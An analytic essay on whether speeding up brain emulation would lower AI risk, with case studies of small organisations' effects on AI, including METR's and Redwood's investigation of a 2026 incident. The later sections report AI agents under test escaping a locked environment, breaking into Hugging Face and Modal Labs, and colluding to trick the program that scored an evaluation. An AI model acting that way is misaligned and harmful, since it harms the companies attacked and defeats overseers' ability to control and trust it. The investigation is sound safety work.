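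*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes running many automated microscopes in parallel to scan a brain in fine detail, which destroys it. Experiments on living neurons outside the body would then help researchers work out how the scanned structures behave. Much of the plan's appeal is that it needs a great deal of engineering but no new theory of intelligence.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

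Bostrom's best-known objection is that starting with emulation means going through two dangerous changes. As Eth reports the argument, de novo AI will ultimately be more powerful, because the structure of the human brain limits what an emulation can become. People would therefore still have to face de novo AI if emulation came first. If de novo AI comes first and goes well, emulation can follow without adding much danger. Eth thought Bostrom seemed undecided at first but later implied he would prefer de novo AI to come first.

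The objection depends on three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the arrival of emulation goes well, *v* the chance that de novo AI then goes well in a world that already has emulations, and *w* the chance that things go well when de novo AI comes first. Starting with emulation ends well with probability *q* × *v*, so it is the better start only when *v* is greater than *w* ÷ *q*.

At a workshop in 2011, a group of people worried about AI put *w* at roughly 14%. Suppose they also thought emulation had an 80% chance of going well (an invented figure). De novo AI would then need only a 17.5% chance of going well after emulation to justify developing emulation first. Someone who thinks de novo AI will probably go well has little reason to want emulation first. If they put *w* at 90% and *q* at 95%, *v* would have to be almost 95%, so emulations would have to remove nearly half of the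 remaining danger just to break even.

### Whether emulation would go well

Eth gave several reasons for thinking *q* is high. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so a slightly inaccurate copy might still be a sane person. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising dangerous people, while nobody has comparable experience with de novo AI. A dangerous emulation would start with roughly human abilities, and none of the seven billion people then alive had taken over the world. It would also be hard to improve quickly, because the brain did not evolve to be easy to modify.

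The comparison with seven billion people is weaker than it looks because people, unlike emulations, can't quickly make a million copies of themselves. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, warned that a "clan" of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. Copies also cooperate more easily than strangers do. So Eth's argument holds best while emulations are few and expensive.

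The first emulation might not be a faithful copy either. Bostrom expected the technology to produce a distorted, only roughly human mind before it could preserve somebody's beliefs and personality. That mind might keep a person's abilities but lose some of her compassion. A screening interview could miss the loss, particularly if the emulation had reasons to hide it.

Even a faithful copy could change later. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of Oxford University argued that successful emulations would begin with human values, so nobody would have to write those values down, but that selection could change them over time. For instance, if employers keep copying whichever emulations work longest without complaint, later emulations may care about little besides work. She thought people could shape the environment to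 make these changes good, but that this would take effort and rules during an economic upheaval.

### Whether emulations would make de novo AI safer

Salamon called emulation an unstable state. If human researchers can design de novo AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so the world moves on to de novo AI unless research stops. She thought passing through emulation probably improves the chance of an intelligence explosion that people control, mainly because it could give careful researchers more time.

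Suppose the leading project is *L* years ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations think *s* times as fast as biological people. The project then has *L* × *s* years of thinking time before the rival catches up. Salamon pointed out that the United States had a four-year lead with the nuclear bomb. With emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a lead that long would give the project 4,000 years of thinking time.

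The speedup applies to thinking, but not to everything researchers do. If an experiment means training an AI model for three months, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed will wait 250 subjective years for the result. Salamon counted it as an advantage that computers would seem slower to emulations, since they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. That's reasonable if the work is mostly mathematics. The advantage is smaller if people learn how to make AI safe mainly by training models and seeing what goes wrong, and much of the work since her talk has been done that way.

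Running an emulation 1,000 times faster also takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. In most runs of the main version of Sandberg's arrival model, hardware is the last thing to be ready. In those runs, the first project would have barely enough computing power for a single emulation, so its four-year lead would stay close to four years.

Reckless projects would also get more thinking time once they had their own emulations. A supporter of developing emulation first can reply that safe AI is probably harder to build than unsafe AI, so before emulation, a careful group needs a large advantage over its rivals to finish first. It is unlikely to have one. A group that controlled the first emulations would have less reason to hurry, since it would already hold a powerful technology. This reply depends on the careful group developing emulation first, and a small research grant does nothing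 to ensure that.

Some of the other benefits Salamon described depend on controlling emulations very tightly. An institution could test the same mind repeatedly, restart it from a saved copy and confine it to a narrow role. She acknowledged that moral objections might prevent this. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long described emulations as an easy case for the moral status of digital minds, because they are so much like us. If he is right, the safest way to use emulations would involve treating people as equipment, so a decent society would give up much of that safety.

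Eth relied more on the character of the people copied. He thought most people who support uploading someone else would choose a person more ethical than themselves, especially when so much is at stake. He also argued that emulations could give a learning AI far more feedback about human values than biological people can, because they think faster. Later developments support this second argument, since companies now train models on human judgments, and good judgments about difficult tasks are slow and expensive to collect.

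However, Eth also considered Robin Hanson's forecast of a world in which emulations do almost all the work. Employers would select emulations for profit, and those selected would probably be smarter, more patient and more careful than most people today, and perhaps better at coordinating, which would help with AI safety. But their economy would be much more competitive, and firms might skip safeguards they could not afford. Hanson's scenario also requires a long gap between emulation and de novo AI. If the gap were only a year or two, emulations might not have time to become cheap, let alone to build institutions.

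There is a fair case that *v* would be higher than *w*, at least for someone as pessimistic as the 2011 group. But Salamon said she was most uncertain about whether anyone can get emulation to arrive first.

### Spillover and the 2011 workshop

Brain emulation needs progress in hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience. Salamon thought hardware was hard to influence and neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, where more research funding could help. But progress in any of the three also speeds up brain-like AI, and neuroscience, where the funder's money would help emulation most, probably speeds it up the most.

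Partial success makes the risk worse. Suppose an emulation project solves 60% of its problems and then runs out of money. It has produced no emulated person to help with safety, but it has published discoveries about learning and memory that AI companies can use. Ambitious projects stop halfway more often than they finish, so a funder has to weigh a small chance of getting an emulation against a much larger chance of getting only these discoveries.

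Supporters of emulation treat this as an open question. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, an account of a workshop run by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, Randal Koene asks whether emulation would help people keep pace with AI or add to the danger.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had asked a similar question at a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit, namely whether humanity should accelerate the technologies behind emulation. In this expert elicitation, participants went through the considerations on each side and turned their judgments into probabilities. According to the workshop's report, they gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly.

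Despite those odds, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. The effect on timelines was the tiebreaker. Participants thought that pushing emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier arrival would make a win less likely, all else being equal. The report also acknowledged many shortcomings in the design of the exercise.

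This is modest evidence. The 14% came from a few people who already shared many views, and they produced it before anyone had seen a large language model. If one consideration worked as a tiebreaker, the others were close to balanced, so a moderate change in any of them could have reversed the advice. Still, their reason counts just as much against speeding up de novo AI as against speeding up emulation, and Muehlhauser and Salamon drew that conclusion too.

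The group also left open whether some parts of emulation research might be safe to speed up even if the field as a whole is not. Eth examined that possibility in 2017.

### Eth's case for neural probes

Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more than the other routes. Hardware doesn't qualify because every route needs it, and general neuroscience doesn't because it also helps the other brain-based route.

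Eth settled on nanoscale neural probes after considering other ways of observing a brain. Electron microscopes can show structures as small as a synapse, but only in dead tissue. MRI scanners can watch a living brain, but not in fine enough detail. Techniques that record from single cells can't cover a large circuit. He thought that only probes inside living tissue could observe both fine detail and activity across many cells.

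Designers of neuromorphic AI don't need most of this detail. They need the brain's general principles, and they can use ordinary algorithms for whatever those principles don't cover. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI. If neuroscience advances faster than the probes do, neuromorphic AI benefits more.

Eth preferred speeding up protective technologies to slowing dangerous ones. Far fewer people work on the protective ones, so each extra person makes a larger proportional difference. Campaigns for a slowdown would face opposition from powerful interests and might provoke a backlash. If they persuaded only the careful developers to stop, the work would be left to the careless ones.

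The 2008 roadmap is a problem for his choice. If Sandberg and Bostrom were right that ordinary microscopes and laboratory experiments are enough, probes aren't the bottleneck, and funding them mostly pays for more neuroscience. Eth strongly doubted that the roadmap's method could gather enough detail, but nobody has emulated a brain by either method, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Eth accepted that probes would also help neuromorphic AI gain on de novo AI, but argued that they might still make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first. Emulation and neuromorphic AI need similar science and will probably be ready at similar times. De novo AI is a different kind of project and may arrive much earlier or later. A two-year gain for emulation over neuromorphic AI should therefore be more likely to change which comes first than a two-year gain for neuromorphic AI over de novo AI.

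We can test the claim with invented numbers and normal distributions. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive on average three years before emulation, with a standard deviation of five years, and five years after de novo AI, with a standard deviation of ten. If the two gaps are independent, the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives before both is 72.6% × 30.9%, or 22.4%. Now suppose that probes help emulation gain two years on neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI gain two years on de novo AI. The chance falls slightly, as Eth predicted, to 57.9% × 38.2%, or 22.1%.

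If neuromorphic AI is on average 15 years behind de novo AI, the same push raises neuromorphic AI's chance of coming first from 4.8% to 5.6%. Emulation overtakes neuromorphic AI as often as before, but this rarely matters because de novo AI has usually already arrived. So Eth's claim can fail when de novo AI has a long lead. Probes may still be worth funding, since emulation's chance of coming first rises here from about 3% to about 8%. But funding them would also make neuromorphic AI, the most dangerous route, slightly more likely to come first, which Eth hoped to avoid.

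### How much a push changes the race

The race that matters most now is between emulation and de novo AI. Let *D* be the year in which de novo AI arrives minus the year in which emulation arrives, so that emulation comes first when *D* is positive. If a funder helps emulation gain *d* years, the result changes only when emulation would otherwise have lost by less than *d* years. For a small *d*:

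increase in the chance that emulation comes first ≈ *d* × (density of *D* at zero)

The density of *D* at zero measures how likely a near-tie is. If *D* has a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 10, emulation is expected to arrive five years after AI but could easily arrive first. A gain of two years then raises emulation's chance of coming first from about 31% to 38%, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. With a mean of −20, the increase is only 1.3 points. With a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 5, it is about 0.01 points.

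A funder has to multiply these increases by the amount of risk that emulation would remove. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 percentage points less likely if emulation comes first, and each year earlier that the first human-level machine arrives adds 0.4 points to the risk. Suppose also that spillover from the research brings de novo AI forward by a tenth of a year, so that emulation has to arrive 2.1 years sooner to gain two years on AI. All of these numbers are invented. The last four columns of the table are in percentage points of risk.

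| Average gap and standard deviation | Increase in chance that emulation comes first | Risk removed | Cost of earlier arrival from emulation's two-year gain | Cost of spillover to de novo AI | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years behind, 10 | 7.4 points | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 20 years behind, 10 | 1.3 points | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 20 years behind, 5 | 0.01 points | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

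The 2011 group's worry about timelines looks less serious here than the group might have expected. Speeding up emulation brings the first machine forward only if emulation arrives first, so this harm almost disappears if emulation is far behind. Spillover is a stronger objection, because AI companies can use the discoveries even if nobody ever finishes an emulation. A funder who thinks emulation has practically no chance should expect the research mainly to help AI companies a little. The table leaves out spillover to neuromorphic AI, so the true harm is probably greater than it shows.

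Uncertainty about the gap between the two dates matters as much as the average gap. A funder who is very unsure of both dates should think it more likely that emulation will unexpectedly come first, and should see more value in a push for it. But AI now helps with brain mapping, so the two dates are linked. If fast progress in AI also means fast progress in emulation, the gap varies less, and whichever technology is behind is more likely to stay behind. Salamon mentioned that a partly controlled AI might produce the first emulation.

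A two-year gain is also far beyond what a small funder can achieve. If a programme spends $300 million a year, a $5 million grant brings emulation forward by about six days, using the simple rule of dividing the grant by annual spending. In the most favourable row of the table, six days raise emulation's chance of coming first by about 0.06 percentage points and lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 17,000, before counting any downsides. To do better, the funder has to relieve a bottleneck or persuade others to contribute much more.

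### Foresight's workshops

In May 2023, Foresight Institute gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire to try to make the plan practical, because many people had begun to expect AGI sooner. It thought the strategy could work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and that effort did not create other risks or ethical problems. These conditions roughly correspond to the average gap, *d* and the costs in the race model.

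The workshop's $3,000 first prize went towards a further meeting to compare methods for imaging neurons, synapses and the proteins in cell membranes. A small funder can usefully pay for this sort of comparison, because it costs little and could stop a larger funder from spending millions on the wrong microscope.

Some speakers made bold claims about cost and speed. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He said scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Logan Collins, then at Washington University, suggested that one dedicated X-ray beamline could image a whole human brain in about a year if technicians first expanded the tissue to enlarge its details. According to Foresight Institute's report, Collins's approach might need longer scans to get enough resolution and contrast to trace neurons.

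Others at the same meeting were much less hopeful. One group wanted to model the whole brain, including its non-neuronal cells and the signals that travel outside synapses. It estimated that a preliminary attempt would cost $3 million and a complete model would take 50 years. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had just cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. If both she and the group were right, dangerous AI would arrive decades before a complete brain model.

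About sixty people attended the 2024 workshop in Berkeley, where working groups made rough estimates for several approaches. Rao stressed that the estimates were speculative, meant only for comparison, and not unanimous.

| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity human emulation | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Low-fidelity mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
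| Low-fidelity human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| AI with social instincts modelled on the brain | $1 million to start | 3 years |

The report's estimates are not even consistent with each other. The summary table gives seven years for a low-fidelity human emulation, but the group that worked on low-fidelity methods expected comprehensive human modelling to take up to twenty. The high-fidelity group thought that a human connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons, would cost billions of dollars, at least twenty times McIntyre's figure for scanning. Most of the people making the estimates wanted to do the work, and technical projects of this size seldom finish early.

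Low-fidelity emulation is the cheaper and faster kind, which appeals to a funder worried about timelines, but it gives up much of the safety that made emulation worth pursuing. Researchers would record a great deal of behaviour and brain activity, then train a neural network to reproduce it without copying every connection. Rao lists as a benefit that the resulting minds would be easy to modify and compatible with current AI methods, but such minds would be close to neuromorphic AI. The original safety argument relied on copying a whole person, including the parts of her mind nobody understands. A network trained to imitate someone's recorded behaviour may act kindly in every recorded situation and quite differently in a new one.

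Foresight's own AI safety grants have gone to early-stage work. Among the recipients who spoke in 2024, Catalin Mitelut was building models of rodent behaviour, Collins was developing his X-ray method, and Roman Bauer was simulating how a brain grows from a single cell. Foresight also proposed a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize, and announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse brain. The $20 million could pay for a very good set of experiments, but it is at most 1% of the estimated cost of a high-fidelity human emulation, so other funders would have to provide the rest.

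By 2025 the aims were broader. Foresight Institute invited another sixty or so people to its *Neurotechnology Workshop* in San Francisco and offered successful project proposals a chance of funding. The listed benefits of neurotechnology included helping humans compete or collaborate with AI and giving insights into building "more human-like AGI". Some people think human-like AI would be easier to align, but Bostrom considered a partly brain-like AI the most dangerous outcome of the strategy.

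### Emulation and de novo AI in 2026

Brain mapping has made progress. Daniel Berger of Harvard described one of the largest results at the 2024 workshop. A team from Harvard and Google reconstructed a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The sample contained about 50,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. The team obtained the sample in 2014, imaged it within a year and published the study in *Science* in 2024, so most of the decade went on analysis and publication.

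Also in 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and recordings of activity from about 75,000 of its neurons. The mouse dataset is closer to what emulation needs, because researchers can compare each recorded neuron's connections with its activity.

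A wiring diagram is still a long way from an emulation. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but turning it into a convincing digital worm has proved very hard. Barry Bentley offered a possible reason at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop. He said that in recordings from the whole worm, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them. Some of the other pairs may be responding to a common cause, so the figure probably overstates how much the wiring diagram leaves out. But if signals outside synapses matter even half as much as Bentley thought, a perfect scan of the connections would not be enough to recreate a worm, let alone a person.

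No one has emulated even a mouse brain, while AI built from scratch is already a large industry. The companies building it spend far more each year than the estimated total cost of emulating a human brain.

Estimates of how far emulation is behind AI depend on whose dates one uses. Suppose, as an example, that human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2032. If somebody committed $3 billion to emulation in 2027 and the 2024 estimate of ten years was right, emulation would be five years behind, and the race would still be worth trying to win. If Sandberg's median date of 2064 is nearer the truth, emulation is 32 years behind. With a standard deviation of ten years, speeding up emulation by two years would then raise its chance of coming first by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The history of work on the worm, and of large scientific projects generally, suggests that the later date is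 more likely.

The plan also doesn't clearly meet Foresight Institute's own conditions. AGI may well be too close. A concerted effort would cost billions of dollars, and small grants can at best help prepare for it. The 2023 participants worried that progress on emulation might speed up AI. The strategy therefore isn't a viable way for a small funder to lower the risk from the first superhuman AI, unless the funder has specific reasons to expect de novo AI to stall.

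The case for developing emulation first could become stronger if governments stopped the most advanced AI development for a long time. If a twenty-year halt moved the average gap from −20 years to zero, with a standard deviation of ten, speeding up emulation by two years would raise the chance that it comes first by 7.9 percentage points instead of 1.3. A funder who thinks such a halt is possible could keep the option open cheaply by paying for better tests of whether a copied circuit has kept a memory, or for a comparison of scanning methods. It should be more careful about funding research into how the circuit learns, since an AI developer could use the answer immediately, without an emulation.

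## Whether small organisations have changed the course of AI, and in which direction

A small funder can't speed up or delay brain emulation by years, but people with modest budgets have sometimes changed the course of de novo AI. A collection of labelled photographs is one of the cheapest and most important examples.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She wanted a dataset with pictures of nearly every kind of object people commonly see. According to *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022), most computer vision researchers were then working on better algorithms, and the most popular dataset for recognising objects covered only twenty kinds. Li thought that even the best algorithm would do badly if the pictures it learned from didn't reflect the real world.

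The difficulty was the labour of checking pictures. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) describes an original plan for 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidate pictures in each and about three people checking every picture. At two pictures a second, that would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. Li had planned to pay students $10 an hour, so the checking would have cost about $1.7 million (an illustrative calculation, not the project's real cost). Her team found it cheaper to use Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for small payments, and hired about 50,000 workers in 167 countries. The finished dataset had 15 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

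Li has said the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. Lee's *How a stubborn computer scientist accidentally launched the deep learning boom* quotes Li's memoir, where she describes two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

The team made ImageNet free to researchers in 2009 and started a yearly competition in 2010. For two years the winners used an established method and improved only slightly on earlier work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, from the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 10.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's, or about 41% fewer mistakes. Large companies quickly switched to neural networks. Li and Krishna write that within a year almost every AI paper was about them, which is surely an exaggeration.

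Neural networks would probably have taken off without ImageNet, only later. In 2009 Hinton's group had already used Nvidia's graphics chips to train one to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. A company with its own huge store of photographs could have built a dataset similar to ImageNet. But the next largest dataset in Li and Deng's comparison had 131,000 pictures, less than 1% of ImageNet's total, so nobody else in academia was close. A delay of one to several years seems a reasonable guess.

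The project achieved what Li intended, since computers now recognise objects very well. Its effect on the rest of AI was an accident. Li and Deng listed the revival of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes", and Lee writes that the team was hardly thinking about neural networks. A funder who read the proposal in 2007 would have seen a way to sort people's photo collections, and even one that wanted AI to arrive later would have had no obvious reason to refuse.

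### DeepMind's first investor

The Singularity Institute, which worried that superhuman AI might destroy humanity, held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. The investor Peter Thiel paid for it. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis, who was starting an AI company called DeepMind, spent a year trying to get invited to speak there because he wanted a minute with Thiel.

Demis Hassabis told the *New York Times* that he had prepared for a year to meet the investor Peter Thiel, Business Insider reported. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so when they spoke briefly at a party at Thiel's house, he explained how the best players use the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel met Hassabis and his two DeepMind co-founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million in the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the founders of OpenAI started their own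 laboratory the following year partly because they didn't want Google to dominate AI.

Jaan Tallinn, who also worried about AI, invested in DeepMind through his fund, which missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He explained this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting the fact that he is sometimes described as one of the original funders. A stake of that size might get the company to listen to an investor, but it wouldn't let him decide how fast the company works.

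The Institute itself gave Hassabis a speaking slot and introduced him to a circle of people, which cost it almost nothing. Hassabis was so determined that he would probably have reached Thiel some other way or found another investor. But few investors in 2010 took human-level AI seriously, and a young company can fail while it looks for money. So the Institute may have saved DeepMind some months, and there is a small chance it saved the company.

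Either way, an organisation that feared rapid progress towards superhuman AI helped one of the companies that produced that progress. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously and hired safety researchers, so someone could argue that the effect was good if less careful people would otherwise have led the field. The Institute could hardly have predicted any of this when it planned a conference programme.

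### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made a much more deliberate attempt to influence a developer. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He has since said that the seat was meant to let the foundation help with governance at a crucial early time.

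The $30 million price drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, found that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, and the grant equalled only 3% of that. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI must also have wanted the public support of a funder known for caring about safety.

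An anonymous writer on the forum page *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The writer says that Sam Altman, who now runs the company, invited the foundation to join and would not have minded a refusal. According to the same account, Karnofsky used his seat to make room for concerns about safety and governance, and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The writer adds that it is hard to establish what difference any one board member makes. The answer seems well informed, but readers can't check who wrote it.

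Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. This suggests that board members have less control over a company than their formal powers imply, though it doesn't show how much influence Karnofsky himself had.

The money probably sped OpenAI up very little. The endorsement may have sped it up more, if it helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety and who then also worked on more capable models. The intended effect was better decisions about safety, but no public evidence is strong enough to show whether that happened. Most small organisations couldn't have tried this, because $30 million is six years' income for a funder with $5 million a year.

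### Learning from human feedback

The longest-running dispute is about research that safety researchers did themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a model. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a system does, so somebody had to learn how to train systems on human judgments. In a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he still stood by the work, though he rejected any vague assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He also denied that the work had done much to speed up commercial AI, arguing that imitation learning,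 in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems.

About two months after ChatGPT came out, a baffled critic in the comments wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone did as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. This gives RLHF too much credit, because OpenAI had also improved the underlying model and put it in a free chat window. But the product would have been much worse without RLHF or a similar method.

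Even if the $10 billion figure is right, it is hard to convert into time saved. Dividing it by the big four companies' planned annual spending of $725 billion gives a saving of five days. If only 1% of that spending is comparable to research (the earlier illustrative guess), the saving is almost seventeen months. The calculation is even less reliable because part of the $725 billion may be a result of ChatGPT.

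Others would probably have developed RLHF fairly soon. A comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and the commenter thinks he would have done RLHF or something equally good. If people had never adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because a cruder method worked just as well.

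This is a good defence against the charge of harm, but it also takes away most of the credit. If Christiano's team brought the method forward by six months, the safety and commercial benefits both came six months earlier. The early start was worth it only if safety researchers used those months better than the companies did. The same commenter noted that most follow-ups to RLHF didn't work very well on GPT-3, so the early start may have gained safety researchers less than they hoped.

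A milder criticism is that safety researchers should have left RLHF to the companies, which needed it for their products, and instead studied the problems it doesn't solve. One such problem is that a model can learn to please its judges rather than do what they want. Defenders can reply that it is hard to study how a method fails before anyone has made it work.

### METR and the Hugging Face attack

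METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has influenced how people describe progress in AI. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first published these measurements in March 2025, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) relies on this trend, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has published its own reading of it.

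People clearly quote METR's measure, but it is much harder to find a decision that it changed. Other groups publish measures of AI progress too, so without METR people would still have known that models were improving quickly, though perhaps not in units that a minister can understand. The effect could also go in either direction, because a regulator may see the curve as a reason for caution while an investor sees it as a reason to buy shares. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the measure will lose its value unless someone pays for longer tasks.

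METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was more clearly connected to a company's conduct. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies: Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026), they used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI but took no payment. The investigation was within a small funder's budget only because OpenAI supplied the credits and the access.

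The agents were taking a test of hacking ability that included some "impossible" challenges. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where much of the activity was about tricking the program that scored their answers. The investigators concluded that the attack came mainly from an effort to understand how that program worked. This matters for safety because agents that look for the scorer may behave well only where they think it will reward them.

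The investigation had limits a funder should notice. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and that nearly all the data came from one week. The investigators could not look into the agents' use of such message boards in training, which had gone on since May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. They also had help from AI agents whose judgment, they admitted, was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

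Without METR and Redwood, OpenAI would still have published its own account of the attack and might have hired a commercial security firm to check it. Such a firm would probably have concentrated on how the agents got in. The non-profits contributed people who already knew how to study why AI agents act as they do, and whom the public had some reason to trust. Earlier donors had paid for that expertise without knowing this attack would happen.

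### What caused the pauses in training

It would be tempting to credit small organisations with the pauses in training that followed, but the order of events is against it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents did it |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Axios reports Altman's remark that the attack forced a pause in training |
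| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their investigation |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon promises the same |
| 20–25 September | Another agent gets past its restrictions, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |

In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". METR's report came out almost four weeks after those remarks.

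Later pauses also followed the companies' own failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments. News agencies attribute OpenAI's September pause to different incidents at the company. Press Trust of India points to the agent that got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press points to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

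More than 1,200 people, including senior executives at AI companies, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They didn't ask anyone to stop. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that accepts the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

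A letter costs very little, but it isn't clear that this one counts as the work of a small organisation. The signatories mattered because they work for the largest companies. Their timing also helped, since they published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the subject was already in the news. The letter probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. Six weeks later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman said he agreed.

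In his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would unilaterally accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's systems from inside it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Of the events in the table, this is the one where small organisations have the best claim to have had some influence, because METR and Redwood had just shown that three outsiders could work inside OpenAI for a few days and publish something critical. But the promises are voluntary, and their value depends on details such as whether evaluators can publish their findings without permission and whether they can choose what to examine, as OpenAI set the scope itself in August.

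The incidents created demand for outside scrutiny, and the non-profits were ready to provide it. They would have been too late if donors had started funding them in July, but without the incidents the same people might have waited years for that kind of access.

### Why slowing is harder than speeding up

A useful result spreads without further help from the person who found it. Suppose five companies read a paper on a cheaper way to train models, and each independently has a 50% chance of seeing its value and adopting it. The chance that at least one adopts it is about 97%, and the others then have to copy it or fall behind.

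A delay needs everyone to cooperate. As an invented example, if five developers agree to stop a dangerous kind of training, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. With twenty developers, the chance is 12%. In practice, one company's decision to continue gives the others a reason to do the same. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may prefer that they all slow down but does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do.

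A pause by one company also delays the frontier less than it appears to. If the leader stops for a year and its nearest rival is three months behind, the world's most capable models arrive only three months later, and from a different company. OpenAI's two-week pause in August can have delayed the frontier by at most two weeks.

Useful results don't always spread fast. ImageNet was free for three years before anyone made much use of it. A safety method that costs developers money won't spread by itself, but RLHF spread because it made models more pleasant to use as well as more obedient. This is awkward for funders, because the features that lead companies to adopt a safety method voluntarily often also make it profitable, and so likely to speed up AI.

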